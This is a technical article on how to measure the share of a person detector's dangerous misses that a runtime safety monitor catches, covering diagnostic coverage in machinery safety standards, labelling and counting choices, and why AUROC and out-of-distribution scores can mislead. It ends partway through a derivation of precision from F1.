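# Measuring what fraction of a person detector's misses a runtime monitor catches

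## What the catch rate is and why a safety assessment needs it

A person detector is a learned model that marks the people in a camera image or in a scan from a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Robot arms, forklifts and delivery robots that share a floor with people can use one to decide when to slow down or stop. The mistake that matters most for safety is the miss, when somebody is standing where the machine could hurt them and the detector marks nobody. A runtime monitor is a second component that watches the detector while the machine is working and raises an alarm when the detector's output looks unreliable. This alarm can stop the machine. The catch rate is the probability that the monitor raises its alarm, given that a dangerous miss is happening. Researchers in fault-tolerant computing call the same quantity coverage.

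*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, a white paper by Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, describes a typical case. A robot arm works in the middle of a production hall. Workers walk around it freely, some carrying boxes, and automated guided vehicles bring goods past it. The arm has to stop for a worker but should keep working when a vehicle comes near, since a collision between arm and vehicle would hurt nobody. A plain obstacle sensor would stop the arm for both, so a learned detector is attractive here. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), makes the same point about emergency braking in cars. A simple laser signal does not distinguish pedestrians from moving vehicles, and a car that stopped for every object would be unavailable too often.

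The Fraunhofer team tested its person detector on 2,520 frames with 7,532 labelled people, and it missed 1,897 of them, about one in four. The team deliberately included hard cases, so this figure doesn't show how often the detector would miss people on an ordinary shift. The detector can miss a worker when a box they are carrying hides most of their body. It can also miss someone bending down to tie a shoe, because most training images show people standing or walking. Clothing such as a fire protection suit can cause a miss too, by making a person look unlike anyone in the training data.

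The team compared this with a target of fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or one in 100,000 hours. Combining several frames before deciding is one way to close the gap. If each frame missed a person with probability 0.2518, independently of the others, all nine frames in a sequence would miss with probability 0.2518⁹, about 4 in a million. (This probability is not directly comparable with the target, which is an hourly rate.) Kurzidem and colleagues point out that this works only if the frames are independent, and for many misses they will not be. At ten frames a second, nine frames take less than a second, and a worker bent over a shoe in one frame is bent over it in all nine. Another component, such as a runtime monitor, has to catch such misses. The rate of dangerous misses that remains is the detector's miss rate multiplied by the share the monitor lets through, so an assessor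 who does not know that share cannot credit the monitor with any reduction in risk.

### What a monitor can look at

Monitors differ mainly in the evidence they use. A confidence monitor raises an alarm when the detector's own scores are low or erratic. An activation monitor compares the values passed between the neural network's layers with those recorded during training. A disagreement monitor compares the detector's output with a second channel, such as another sensor or algorithm, and raises an alarm when the two contradict each other. A distance monitor estimates how far the current input is from the detector's training data. Inputs that are far away are called out-of-distribution (OOD) data.

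Confidence is the simplest evidence to use, but a network can give a wrong answer with a high score. Ferreira and colleagues count this well-known weakness among the basic obstacles to using learned perception where safety depends on it. Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025), in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, reach the same conclusion and say the problem occurs in unfamiliar scenes, where an alarm is most needed. Activation monitors use more information than the confidence score. One design that Schotschneider and colleagues survey stores the range of values each hidden neuron took during training and flags any input that pushes a neuron outside its range. However, activation monitors often need a lot of computing power.

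Ferreira and colleagues warn against using distance from the training data as a proxy for error, because some out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are harmless and some familiar inputs still produce errors. Fresh paint on the hall floor might move every image away from the training set without hiding anybody, while the detector might miss a worker crouching behind a familiar pallet in an image that a distance monitor rates as normal. Ferreira and colleagues want researchers to judge monitors by how well they detect incorrect predictions. The catch rate does this for one kind of incorrect prediction, a missed person.

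Few published monitors aim at that sort. Schotschneider and colleagues tabulate sixteen monitors and the events each one captures. Most are listed as capturing out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs or adversarial attacks (inputs altered to fool the network). Only one, by Yatbaz and colleagues, is listed as capturing missed objects.

### Why a miss is harder to monitor than a wrong detection

If the detector mistakes a coat on a hook for a person, it outputs a box around the coat, with a score. A monitor can check the score, run a second model on that part of the image, or wait to see whether the box is still there in the next frame. When the detector misses a worker, there may be no box to check. The output can then be identical to the output for an empty hall, so a monitor that has only this output must raise an alarm in both cases or in neither. Some detectors also produce weak candidate boxes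 that fall below their cut-off, and a monitor can use those, but the network produces none for a worker it barely responds to.

The evidence therefore has to come from somewhere other than the final output. The monitor by Yatbaz and colleagues detects missed objects using activation patterns from several layers of a lidar detector's backbone, the part of the network that turns raw data into features. Schotschneider and colleagues report that earlier layers worked better than the last one. This may be because the early layers retain traces of the object that later processing discards.

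Kurzidem and colleagues instead added a classical motion-detection algorithm, which involves no learning. It can pick up movement where the detector marks nobody, and it does not depend on a person looking like the people in a training set. But it can miss a worker who keeps still and so produces little movement, and the arm will stop for a passing vehicle unless the system can attribute the movement to the vehicle.

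The missing output also makes misses harder to count. Unlike a false detection, a miss may leave no entry in the log. Finding it requires a reference channel, which is a source of truth independent of both the detector and the monitor, such as human labels.

### The two-by-two table

At any moment a dangerous miss is either happening or not, and the monitor is either raising an alarm or silent. The table below gives the four combinations, with invented counts for 10,000 frames. (One can also count seconds or whole episodes, and the choice affects the result.)

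| | Alarm | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous miss | *a* = 40 caught misses | *b* = 10 uncaught misses | 50 |
| No dangerous miss | *c* = 199 false trips | *d* = 9,751 quiet frames | 9,950 |
| Total | 239 | 9,761 | 10,000 |

The catch rate comes from the top row alone:

*C* = P(alarm | dangerous miss) = *a* / (*a* + *b*) = 40 / 50 = 0.80

A false trip is an alarm that stops or slows the machine although the detector missed nobody. The false-trip rate per frame comes from the second row:

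*F* = P(alarm | no dangerous miss) = *c* / (*c* + *d*) = 199 / 9,950 = 0.02

Precision comes from the alarm column and is the share of alarms that have a real miss behind them:

Precision = P(dangerous miss | alarm) = *a* / (*a* + *c*) = 40 / 239 ≈ 0.17

At ten frames a second, a monitor with a false-trip rate of 2 percent per frame raises a false alarm on 199 of 10,000 frames, in less than 17 minutes. Few sites would put up with that, even if many of those frames run together into single stops. A false-trip rate therefore needs a stated unit, either per frame or per operating hour.

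Precision is easy to confuse with the catch rate because both involve the 40 caught misses, but precision also depends on how often the detector misses. Suppose a better detector produces 5 dangerous misses in 10,000 frames instead of 50, and *C* and *F* stay the same. The monitor now catches 4 misses and still causes about 200 false trips, so precision drops to about 2 percent even though the monitor works as well as before. Low precision is therefore weak evidence against a monitor. It still matters on site, because people will lose patience with a machine that keeps stopping for no reason and may look for a way around the monitor. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023), the current standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, has a clause on minimizing the motivation to defeat safety functions.

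Plain accuracy is misleading here. The monitor in the table is right in 9,791 of 10,000 frames, or 97.9 percent. A monitor that never raises an alarm would catch no misses but would be right in 99.5 percent of frames.

The catch rate has the opposite weakness. A monitor that always raises an alarm catches every miss, so *b* is zero and *C* is 1, but *F* is also 1 and the machine never moves. A monitor that raises its alarm at random in 2 percent of frames catches about 2 percent of the misses, or one of the 50 in the table. A catch rate of 0.80 is therefore far better than chance at *F* = 0.02 but no better than chance at *F* = 0.80. Most monitors compute a score and compare it with a threshold, and a more sensitive threshold raises both *C* and *F*, or at least lowers neither. A threshold, together with the catch rate and false-trip rate it yields, is called an operating point, and a catch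 rate is meaningful only as part of one.

### Diagnostic coverage in the safety standards

Safety engineers already work with a quantity of this shape. Two standards matter for machines: IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, and ISO 13849-1, the machine-control standard already mentioned. Both use diagnostic coverage, or DC. A part of a control system has some rate of dangerous failures, λ_D, and its built-in tests detect a portion of them, λ_DD. Then

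DC = λ_DD / λ_D

with both rates summed over the parts in question. If a circuit has 200 dangerous failures per billion hours and its tests detect 180 of them, its DC is 90 percent. The glossary entry Schneider Electric's *diagnostic coverage* gives this ratio together with a definition from IEC 61508, which speaks of dangerous hardware failures and automatic diagnostic tests. For ISO 13849-1, Hauke, Bömer and colleagues (2025), in *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen*, a guide from the institute for occupational safety of the German accident insurers, define DC as the detected share of all possible dangerous failures and list four bands:

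| Band | Diagnostic coverage | Dangerous failures that go undetected |
|---|---|---|
| None | below 60% | more than 40% |
| Low | 60% to below 90% | more than 10%, up to 40% |
| Medium | 90% to below 99% | more than 1%, up to 10% |
| High | 99% or more | 1% or less |

The top of the scale is demanding because going from 90 to 99 percent coverage means dividing the undetected failures by ten, while going from 60 to 90 percent means dividing them by four (right-hand column). The standard's simplified calculation also uses only the lower edge of each band, so 97 percent coverage counts as 90 percent.

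These bands are current. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 replaced the 2015 edition, for which *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) gives the same limits. IEC 61508 is still in its second edition, from 2010. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists the third edition for early 2027, and *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, a catalogue entry from the Albanian standards directorate (DPS), shows that its software part has been at the formal approval stage since June 2026.

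Detection alone does not earn the credit. Hauke and colleagues write, "Detection of a dangerous failure is only the beginning." The system must then bring about a safe state in time, through a shut-off path that works even if the normal one has failed. The guides accept a warning alone only where the risk is low and the system has no way to reach a safe state. By this standard, a monitor that only sets off an alarm in the control room has caught little, however accurate it is.

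Designers seldom measure DC for ordinary hardware. Instead, they look up the test measure that fits in an annex to ISO 13849-1, which lists typical measures with estimated values. Hauke and colleagues urge care even then, since the effectiveness of some measures can vary between 0 and 99 percent with the application. Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, likewise defines the related term *fault coverage* (2015) as a proportion of faults "under given conditions". Designers have less to look up for learned detectors. Kurzidem and colleagues found that the machinery standards offer little guidance on how to mitigate a learned model's errors or which metrics to use.

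The timing also differs. Welded relay contacts stay welded, so a test can find the fault before anyone needs the relay. As a rule of thumb for single-channel systems, Hauke and colleagues recommend at least 100 tests for each demand on the safety function, unless the test runs at the moment of demand and fast enough for the system to reach the safe state before any harm. A monitor on a person detector depends on that exception, because a miss begins only when the person is already there.

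ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2022), the final draft of the current edition, defines a failure as the termination of a device's ability to perform a required function. But a detector that misses a crouching worker may detect the same worker a second later, when the worker is upright. Diagnostic coverage was developed for component faults, and experts dispute whether it applies to a learned model's misses, but an assessor needs the catch rate either way.

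## Deciding what counts as a dangerous miss and as a catch

Counting dangerous misses and catches requires deciding how closely a detector's box must fit a person, where the person must be, how long the miss must last and how soon the alarm must come. These choices can change the result a great deal.

### Matching boxes to people

To find the misses, an evaluator compares the detector's boxes with boxes that human annotators drew around every person. Anyone without a matching detector box counts as a miss. Studies of camera detectors usually match boxes by their overlap, or intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Identical boxes have an overlap of 1, and a match usually requires an overlap of at least 0.5.

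A detection can fail this test and still stop the arm. Suppose a pallet hides a worker's legs and hips. The annotator's box covers the whole body, while the detector's box covers only the visible 45 percent. The overlap is 0.45, so the worker counts as a miss, although the arm would have stopped. The same can happen when two workers stand close together and the detector draws one box. That box can match only one of them, so the other counts as a miss.

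A stricter threshold adds more such cases. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, require an overlap of 0.7 from a detector that finds runways for landing aircraft. The aircraft computes its position from where the runway lies in the image, so a strict threshold makes sense there, but an arm that only has to stop needs much less precision.

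Lidar studies often match detections to labels by the distance on the ground between their centres instead of by overlap. *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026) explains that overlap is unstable when only a few laser returns come back, from one part of an object. But the permitted distance is again a choice. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026), a study of a monitor for a car's lidar detector, allows 3 metres. That may be reasonable for a car detecting objects 50 metres ahead, but next to a robot arm, a false detection 2.5 metres from a missed worker would count as a detection of that worker.

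The number of misses also depends on the detector's confidence threshold, the score below which it discards a box. A lower threshold produces fewer misses but more false detections. Yatbaz and colleagues keep every box scoring above 0.1, while Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, use 0.5 for a camera detector. The evaluator should use the same threshold that the machine will use on site. If the evaluation counts a worker with a score of 0.2 as detected but the machine ignores every score below 0.5, the machine will keep moving and the log will show no miss.

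### The danger zone and the minimum duration

Matching finds every missed person, including someone behind a fence on the far side of the hall. A miss is dangerous only if the person is where the machine could harm them, for long enough to matter.

*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares three missed objects in one driving scene. One was a vehicle ahead in the car's own lane, which the detector missed for 38 frames. The other two were on the opposite road, and only a deliberately cautious collision check that ignored lanes flagged them. The danger from the vehicle ahead also depended on how the car could respond. The braking needed to avoid it reached the top of the metric's scale, 10 m/s², but a gentle lane change would have been enough. A fixed robot arm cannot steer around a person, so the zone in which a miss counts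 as dangerous should depend on how fast the arm can stop.

Restricting the zone in which misses count can exclude nearly all of them. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) scored monitors on driving images twice, once against any missed object and once against only hazardous misses, meaning missed cars in a region directly ahead. Their figures imply that 40 to 47 percent of the images contained a missed object, but only about half a percent contained a hazardous miss. (These shares vary between rows of their tables, although they should depend only on the detector.) Their own monitor raised an alarm on about 3.2 percent of images in both scorings. More than half of those alarms were on images with a missed object, but none were on images with a hazardous miss. This is weak evidence against the monitor, because only about a dozen images contained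 a hazardous miss, and random alarms at the same rate would catch none of them about two times in three. The monitor's success against ordinary misses is also not evidence that it can catch hazardous ones.

The duration of a miss matters because machines rarely act on a single frame. *The missing link* (2021) defines a hazardous misperception pattern as a sequence of frame errors that, in a given driving situation, causes hazardous behaviour. Its example is a car that fails to detect oncoming traffic over several frames and therefore turns left. Salvi and colleagues assume a system in which a tracker keeps each detected car until the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames. Five more misses lead to a crash, so at ten frames a second the whole sequence takes 1.4 seconds.

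A similar calculation works for the arm. Suppose the danger zone begins 2 metres from the arm, workers walk at up to 1.6 metres per second, and the arm needs 0.4 seconds to process a stop signal and come to rest. A worker could reach the arm 1.25 seconds after entering the zone, so the signal has to come within 0.85 seconds. A miss that ends sooner is harmless, because the detector can still stop the arm itself. A miss that lasts longer is dangerous, and the monitor catches it only if it raises its alarm within those 0.85 seconds. At ten frames a second, a miss becomes dangerous in its ninth frame, and the alarm has to come in the first eight. A miss that begins when the worker is already closer than 2 metres leaves less time.

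### Three labels in use

Most published studies of monitors give each frame a single label, error or no error, and judge the monitor by how well it predicts that label. Zimmermann and colleagues label a photograph unsafe if any person in it has no matching box at an overlap of 0.5. Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, use the same overlap but label a frame an error if the detector misses an object of any class, whether a vehicle or a person. Yatbaz and colleagues label a lidar frame an error if any road user, from a pedestrian to a trailer, has no detection within 3 metres. They consider only a corridor extending 50 metres ahead of the car and 5.5 metres to each side.

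| Label | Harmless cases that count as misses | Dangerous cases that don't count |
|---|---|---|
| Any person unmatched at overlap 0.5 (Zimmermann and colleagues) | A distant spectator; a worker whose box covers only the upper body | A second missed person in the same image |
| Any object of any class unmatched at overlap 0.5 (Keser and Knoll) | A parked car across the street | A missed person in a frame that already contains a missed car |
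| Any road user unmatched within 3 m in a forward corridor (Yatbaz and colleagues) | A parked truck at the edge of the corridor; a detection 3.5 m out of place | A pedestrian 6 m to the side, about to step into the road; a missed person with a false detection nearby |

Zimmermann and colleagues' label is the closest to a person detector's task because it covers only people. They label a whole image unsafe if the detector misses even one face at the back of a crowd, and their test set has about four people per photograph (10,777 labelled people in 2,693 photographs). They concede that this all-or-nothing label may be too coarse for some uses. Because it applies to single photographs, it also treats a miss that would have lasted a tenth of a second the same as one that would have lasted a minute.

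With Keser and Knoll's label, a monitor could score well without reacting to any missed person if most of the missed objects are vehicles. Their matching also requires the right class, so a person detected as a vehicle counts as a miss. This error is harmless for a car that brakes for both, but for the Fraunhofer arm, which keeps working when a vehicle approaches, it is as dangerous as not detecting the person at all.

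Of the three, only Yatbaz and colleagues restrict the zone. They acknowledge that their label does not separate a complete omission from a badly placed detection. They also tried matching distances between 1 and 4 metres. With a stricter distance, the same monitor on the same dataset was better at ranking error frames above the others, but its false-alarm rate at a catch rate of 95 percent stayed about the same.

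### Errors in the annotation

All of these labels depend on human annotators, who also miss people. *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* (2025) reports that the annotations of nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, often leave out very distant pedestrians whom a careful viewer can see. Human test subjects did worse than expected on images labelled as containing nobody, most likely because they noticed people the annotators had not marked. Yatbaz and colleagues use the same dataset, though their 50-metre limit should exclude some of these cases.

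If the detector misses an unlabelled person, the miss is left out of the denominator of the catch rate, and an alarm that caught it counts as a false trip. Labellers may also draw a box where there is nobody, for example around a poster or a spot that a worker has just left. The detector correctly marks nothing there, but the evaluator records a miss, which counts as uncaught if the monitor raises no alarm.

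False misses, which come from labelling errors, distort the measured catch rate more when the detector is better. The detector in the Fraunhofer test missed 1,897 of 7,532 labelled people. If one label in a hundred were wrong, that would add about 75 false misses, which would hardly matter. But a detector that missed only one person in a hundred would have about 75 real misses, so the same labelling errors would double the count. A monitor that caught 80 percent of the real misses and raised no alarm on the false ones would then appear to catch 40 percent.

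Keser and Knoll show two apparent false alarms that they attribute to missing labels. In one image, the detector found distant vehicles that the annotators had not marked, and in the other it found an unmarked bicycle. They suggest that their monitor can reveal such gaps in the labels. But the detector had found these objects, so labelling them would not create a miss, and both alarms would still be false. Adding a label turns a false alarm into a catch only if the detector also missed the object.

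Correcting the labels can also bias the catch rate. In the earlier example of 10,000 frames, the monitor caught 40 of 50 misses and raised 199 false alarms. If an evaluator re-examines only the false alarms and finds that 20 of them were real misses that the annotators overlooked, the catch rate rises from 40/50 to 60/70, or from 80 to 86 percent. But any overlooked misses among the 9,751 quiet frames remain uncounted, and each one would lower the catch rate. The evaluator should therefore re-examine a random sample of quiet frames with the same care.

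### When an alarm counts as a catch

An alarm should count as a catch if it comes during the miss and before the deadline. Published rules are often looser. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a monitor that predicts collisions on a self-driving car's planned path rather than missed people, but the same counting problem arises. The paper counts a dangerous episode as detected if an alarm occurs at any time from 3 seconds before the episode starts until it ends. Early warnings are reasonable there because the planned path is also 3 seconds long.

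For a person detector, this rule is too generous because it counts alarms that come too late and alarms that may come too early. An alarm in the last frame of a two-second miss comes long after the arm could have reached the worker. An alarm that ends two seconds before the worker enters the zone helps only if the arm stays stopped until somebody resets it.

Early warning is also hard to demonstrate, because many misses persist. If the detector is missing a pedestrian now, it will probably still be missing them half a second later, so a monitor can predict the later error by detecting the present one. Yatbaz and colleagues trained versions of their monitor to predict errors up to 2.5 seconds ahead, and the predictions were only slightly worse at 1.5 seconds than for the current frame. They say that these results do not show how long before a miss begins the monitor can give warning. Their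 dataset has labels only every half second, which would be too coarse to check a deadline of 0.85 seconds.

Some alarms coincide with a miss by chance, and a longer window makes this more likely. If a monitor raises alarms at random in 2 percent of frames, each frame independently of the others, the probability of at least one alarm in *n* frames is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. When any alarm before the end of a miss counts as a catch, this monitor would catch about 70 percent of misses that last 60 frames, or six seconds. With a deadline of eight frames, it would catch about 15 percent. An evaluator can estimate the share of catches due to chance by shifting the whole record of alarms in time by several random amounts and scoring it against the same misses after each shift.

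An alarm is harder to classify when it responds to something other than the missed person. For example, the monitor might react to glare on the floor while the detector misses a worker in the shade. There is a good case for counting this as a catch, because the arm stops, the worker is safe, and the catch rate depends on whether an alarm came, not on why. The monitor of Salvi and colleagues works entirely in this way. It uses the weather, the type of road, the time of day and the image quality, so it can detect bad conditions but not that a particular car is missing from the detector's output.

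The argument against counting such a catch is that it may not happen again. If the site puts up a blind, the glare and the alarms will stop, but the detector may go on missing workers in the shade. Credit also depends on what the alarm triggers. An alarm that stops the whole machine protects the worker whatever its cause, but one that only makes a second model examine the glaring patch of floor does not, so the miss remains uncaught. A sensible compromise is to count every alarm that would have protected the person and to report separately how many of them obviously had another cause.

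### One log, three catch rates

The unit of counting can change the result even when the matching rule, the zone and the deadline stay the same. The invented log below contains four encounters, each a continuous period in which a person is in the danger zone. The camera records ten frames a second, and the alarm has to come within the first eight frames of the miss.

| Encounter | Frames in which the detector misses the person | Of these, frames with an alarm | First alarm |
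|---|---|---|---|
| A: worker crouching by a pallet | 60 | 55 | frame 6 |
| B: worker carrying one end of a panel | 20 | 0 | none |
| C: worker carrying the other end, in the same 20 frames as B | 20 | 0 | none |
| D: worker in a fire protection suit | 20 | 5 | frame 16 |

If we count frames, the monitor catches 60 percent of the misses, because the detector misses somebody in 100 frames (B and C share theirs) and the alarm is on in 60 of them. If we count each missed person in each frame separately, B and C, the workers with the panel, contribute 40 misses instead of 20, so the rate is 60 out of 120, or 50 percent. If we count encounters, the rate is one out of four, or 25 percent, because the alarm in D comes too late and only A counts as a catch.

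The frame count is so favourable here because one long miss supplies 55 of the 60 alarm frames. It can also understate how well a monitor works. If a single alarm in the third frame of a 60-frame miss stops the arm until somebody resets it, the worker is safe, but the monitor scores only one frame in 60. Xiong and colleagues moved to counting episodes because a single hazardous situation produces a run of consecutive positive frames. They also count each run of consecutive alarm frames as one event, and treat it as a false alarm if nothing dangerous happens during it or in the following 3 seconds.

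For a person detector, the encounter is the best unit for the headline figure because an injury happens to a particular person on a particular occasion. If the detector loses the same worker twice in one encounter, the encounter should count as caught only if the monitor catches both misses. Counting encounters gives a much smaller sample, since hours of recording may contain thousands of missed frames but only a few dozen encounters with a miss. However, neighbouring frames are too alike to count as separate evidence.

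### Scoring by errors or by accidents

One can go further and count harm directly. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three metrics for this. They start from two scores, a safety score *S* for how safe the events after a prediction turn out to be, and a mission score *M* for how much work the system gets done. Averaged over the test cases, the metrics are:

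Safety gain = *S*(detector with monitor) − *S*(detector alone)

Residual hazard = *S*(perfect detector) − *S*(detector with monitor)

Availability cost = *M*(detector alone) − *M*(detector with monitor)

Safety gain is the hazard the monitor removes, and residual hazard is what remains. Their sum is the hazard of the detector alone, so safety gain divided by this sum is the share of the hazard the monitor removes. This share equals the catch rate if every dangerous miss carries the same weight and every catch removes the whole danger. The metrics also account for alarms that make things worse. For example, Guerin and colleagues describe a drone making an emergency landing, where rejecting a good site may leave only bad ones.

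They tried the metrics in a driving simulator. A pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, and an emergency brake stops the car if the detector places a pedestrian in a region in front of it. The monitor also stops the car if the image has too little contrast or if detection boxes appear implausibly suddenly. The team ran the scenario 53 times with smoke, sun flare, noise and other disturbances added to the images, and scored the same monitor in two ways. The first was based on detector errors, so any frame with a missed or false detection was dangerous, and any alarm on such a frame removed the danger. The second was based on accidents, so the monitor gained safety only if it prevented a collision, and lost availability for every frame in which an alarm kept the car stopped.

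| Scoring | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of hazard removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By detector errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 | 76% |
| By accidents prevented | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 | 50% |

The monitor handles three quarters of the hazard with little downside when judged by detector errors, but it prevents half of the accidents and cuts the car's running time by 80 percent. The safety figures are based on few events, since 15 percent of 53 runs is about eight accidents, and the monitor prevented four of them.

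The gap in availability arises because the car does not start again once it brakes. One false alarm early in a 220-frame run therefore keeps the car stopped for nearly the whole run, while the error scoring counts only one wrong frame. A car that could drive on after a false alarm would lose less than 80 percent. On the safety side, false detections also count as errors, so alarms on ghost pedestrians can raise a monitor's score without preventing any collision. The simulation also understates the danger of late alarms, because Guerin and colleagues assume that the car stops from one frame to the next.

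Scoring by accidents needs a simulator or a staged test, because nobody can let collisions happen on site. For ordinary recordings, the nearest substitute is to count encounters, using a danger zone and a deadline. Researchers don't always use the three metrics in their stronger form. Dario and colleagues, working with single images of runways, reduce them to proportions of images and treat an image as dangerous if it contains any missed or false detection. They had little alternative because their images were unconnected, but in the braking simulation this was the scoring that made the monitor look good.

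## Turning published scores into a catch rate

Few papers on monitors report a catch rate together with its false-trip rate. Most report a single score that covers all thresholds, and many test how well the monitor detects unfamiliar images rather than errors. A little arithmetic converts some of these scores into a catch rate, but others give only a bound or no usable information.

### Unfamiliar images are not the same as errors

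Much research on monitors deals with out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. In a typical benchmark, researchers train a network on one collection of images, mix test images from that collection with images from others, and score a monitor by how well it separates the two groups. The score doesn't depend on whether the network gets an image right.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured how much this matters. They used image classifiers, which give each picture a single label such as "cat" or "truck". For each of three datasets of small pictures, they built nine OOD sets: three with new kinds of object, three with the ordinary test images brightened, blurred or pixelated, and three with adversarial attacks. They tested each of the 27 OOD sets with two network designs.

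They then simulated a perfect OOD detector, which flags every image from the OOD set and no others. This is easy because the experimenters know where each image came from. The detector's median catch rate for the network's errors was highest on new kinds of object, but still below 93 percent, and it was lower for altered images and adversarial attacks. The errors it missed were all on ordinary test images.

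Even these figures are too favorable, because they depend on how many strange images the test contains. One of the classifiers correctly labels 93.7 percent of ordinary test images, but only 55.2 percent of the same images at three times the brightness. In a test with 1,000 images of each kind, the network would make 63 errors on the ordinary images and 448 on the bright ones. A perfect OOD detector would flag all the bright images, so it would catch 448 of the 511 errors, or 88 percent, and 552 of its 1,000 alarms would be false. Now suppose that only one image in a hundred is too bright, which is closer to normal operation. In 10,000 images, the network would make about 624 errors on ordinary images and 45 on bright ones, and the same perfect detector would catch 7 percent of all the errors.

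Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors in pairs, once by how well they spotted OOD images and once by how well they spotted errors, and the rankings differed. An activation monitor called Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors but had no such lead on the OOD task. Someone choosing from an OOD leaderboard could therefore pass over the monitor with the highest catch rate, although that monitor probably also raises more false alarms than its rivals.

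These experiments date from before 2025 and concern classifiers of small images, so their numbers are weak evidence about a person detector. OOD detection also did best on new kinds of object, which matter least here. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs must mislabel a frog, but a person detector that wasn't trained on a new model of forklift makes no mistake as long as it marks the driver. The distinction between strange inputs and errors still applies to detectors, and Dario and colleagues use it for their runway detector.

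Many OOD monitors don't reliably detect OOD images either. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that these monitors instead measure whether an image produces unusual values inside the network or an uncertain label. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. A widely used distance monitor was barely better than chance at picking out the dogs, because the training hadn't required the network to learn how dogs differ from cats. Label uncertainty may be the more useful signal for finding errors, but a detector that misses a worker may produce no label whose uncertainty can be measured.

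Guérin and colleagues still recommend including OOD images in tests that score monitors on errors, and note that such tests rarely do so. This is good advice for a production hall too. The test should include the fire protection suit and the fogged lens, but a monitor should get credit only if the detector missed somebody.

### What AUROC measures

The most common score in this literature is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the catch rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. Random scores would give an area of 0.5, and perfect scores would give an area of 1. AUROC is also the probability that the monitor gives a higher alarm score to a randomly chosen frame with a miss than to a randomly chosen frame without one.

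This makes it a measure of ranking over all frames, and two monitors can have the same AUROC and behave very differently at the thresholds a site could use. Consider two invented monitors:

- Monitor A gives 60 percent of misses a higher score than any quiet frame. Its scores for the other 40 percent are no different from its scores for quiet frames. It might be a monitor that recognizes a dirty lens and nothing else.
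- Monitor B gives 60 percent of quiet frames a lower score than any miss. Its scores for the other 40 percent of quiet frames are no different from its scores for misses. It might be a motion sensor, which stays silent in an empty hall but reacts in the same way to a missed worker and a passing vehicle.

For both monitors, a random pair of frames has a 0.6 probability of falling into the clear-cut group, which the monitor always ranks correctly. It ranks the remaining pairs correctly half the time, so its AUROC is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80.

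| False-alarm rate per frame | Catch rate of monitor A | Catch rate of monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 60.0% | 0.25% |
| 1% | 60.4% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 64% | 25% |
| 40% | 76% | 100% |

Monitor B overtakes monitor A only when false alarms affect about 29 percent of quiet frames. At ten frames a second, even 1 percent means 360 frames with a false alarm every hour, so the rows that matter to a site are at the top of the table.

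A monitor with a high AUROC can still catch no misses at a low false-alarm rate. Suppose a flickering lamp causes the monitor to give its highest scores to 1 percent of quiet frames, and the monitor ranks all other frames perfectly. Its AUROC is 0.99, but it catches nothing until the threshold is low enough to flag all of those quiet frames. In general, an AUROC of *A* does not by itself guarantee any catches at false-alarm rates below 1 − *A*.

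*Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (Rashidi, 2026) converts AUROC into alarms per hour for surveillance software that flags unusual events, such as a bicycle on a footpath. The software had an average AUROC of 0.704 on the datasets that supplied its examples of normal footage. Rashidi set the threshold to flag 90 percent of the unusual frames and assumed ten frames a second, which gave a median of about 26,400 false alarms per hour, out of 36,000 frames. The same conversion also works for software that monitors a person detector.

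### A better AUROC with more missed errors

Keser and Knoll report both AUROC and results at a single threshold, so their paper shows how far the two can diverge. Their monitor, LFA, is a small network that reads values from four stages of a detector's backbone and learns which stages to rely on. They compared it with three simpler monitors on two driving datasets, KITTI and BDD100K, and with two detectors, DETR and Faster R-CNN. LFA had the highest AUROC in all four combinations. (An error frame here is one with any missed object, so none of these figures is a catch rate for missed people.)

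| Dataset and detector | Monitor | AUROC | Error frames missed | False alarms per 1,000 error frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | LFA | 0.912 | 21.0% | 13 |
| KITTI, DETR | Last backbone stage only | 0.891 | 6.0% | 36 |
| KITTI, DETR | Confidence scores only | 0.854 | 18.1% | 30 |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | LFA | 0.716 | 3.1% | 438 |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | Confidence scores only | 0.701 | 16.5% | 302 |

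On KITTI with DETR, the monitor with the best AUROC misses more error frames than either of the others shown. On BDD100K with Faster R-CNN, a monitor with a mediocre AUROC of 0.716 misses only 3 percent of error frames.

The explanation is probably that the thresholds differ. Keser and Knoll do not give false-alarm rates, but they do give F1, the harmonic mean of precision and catch rate, and precision follows from it:

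Precision = *F1* × *C* / (2*C* − *F1*)

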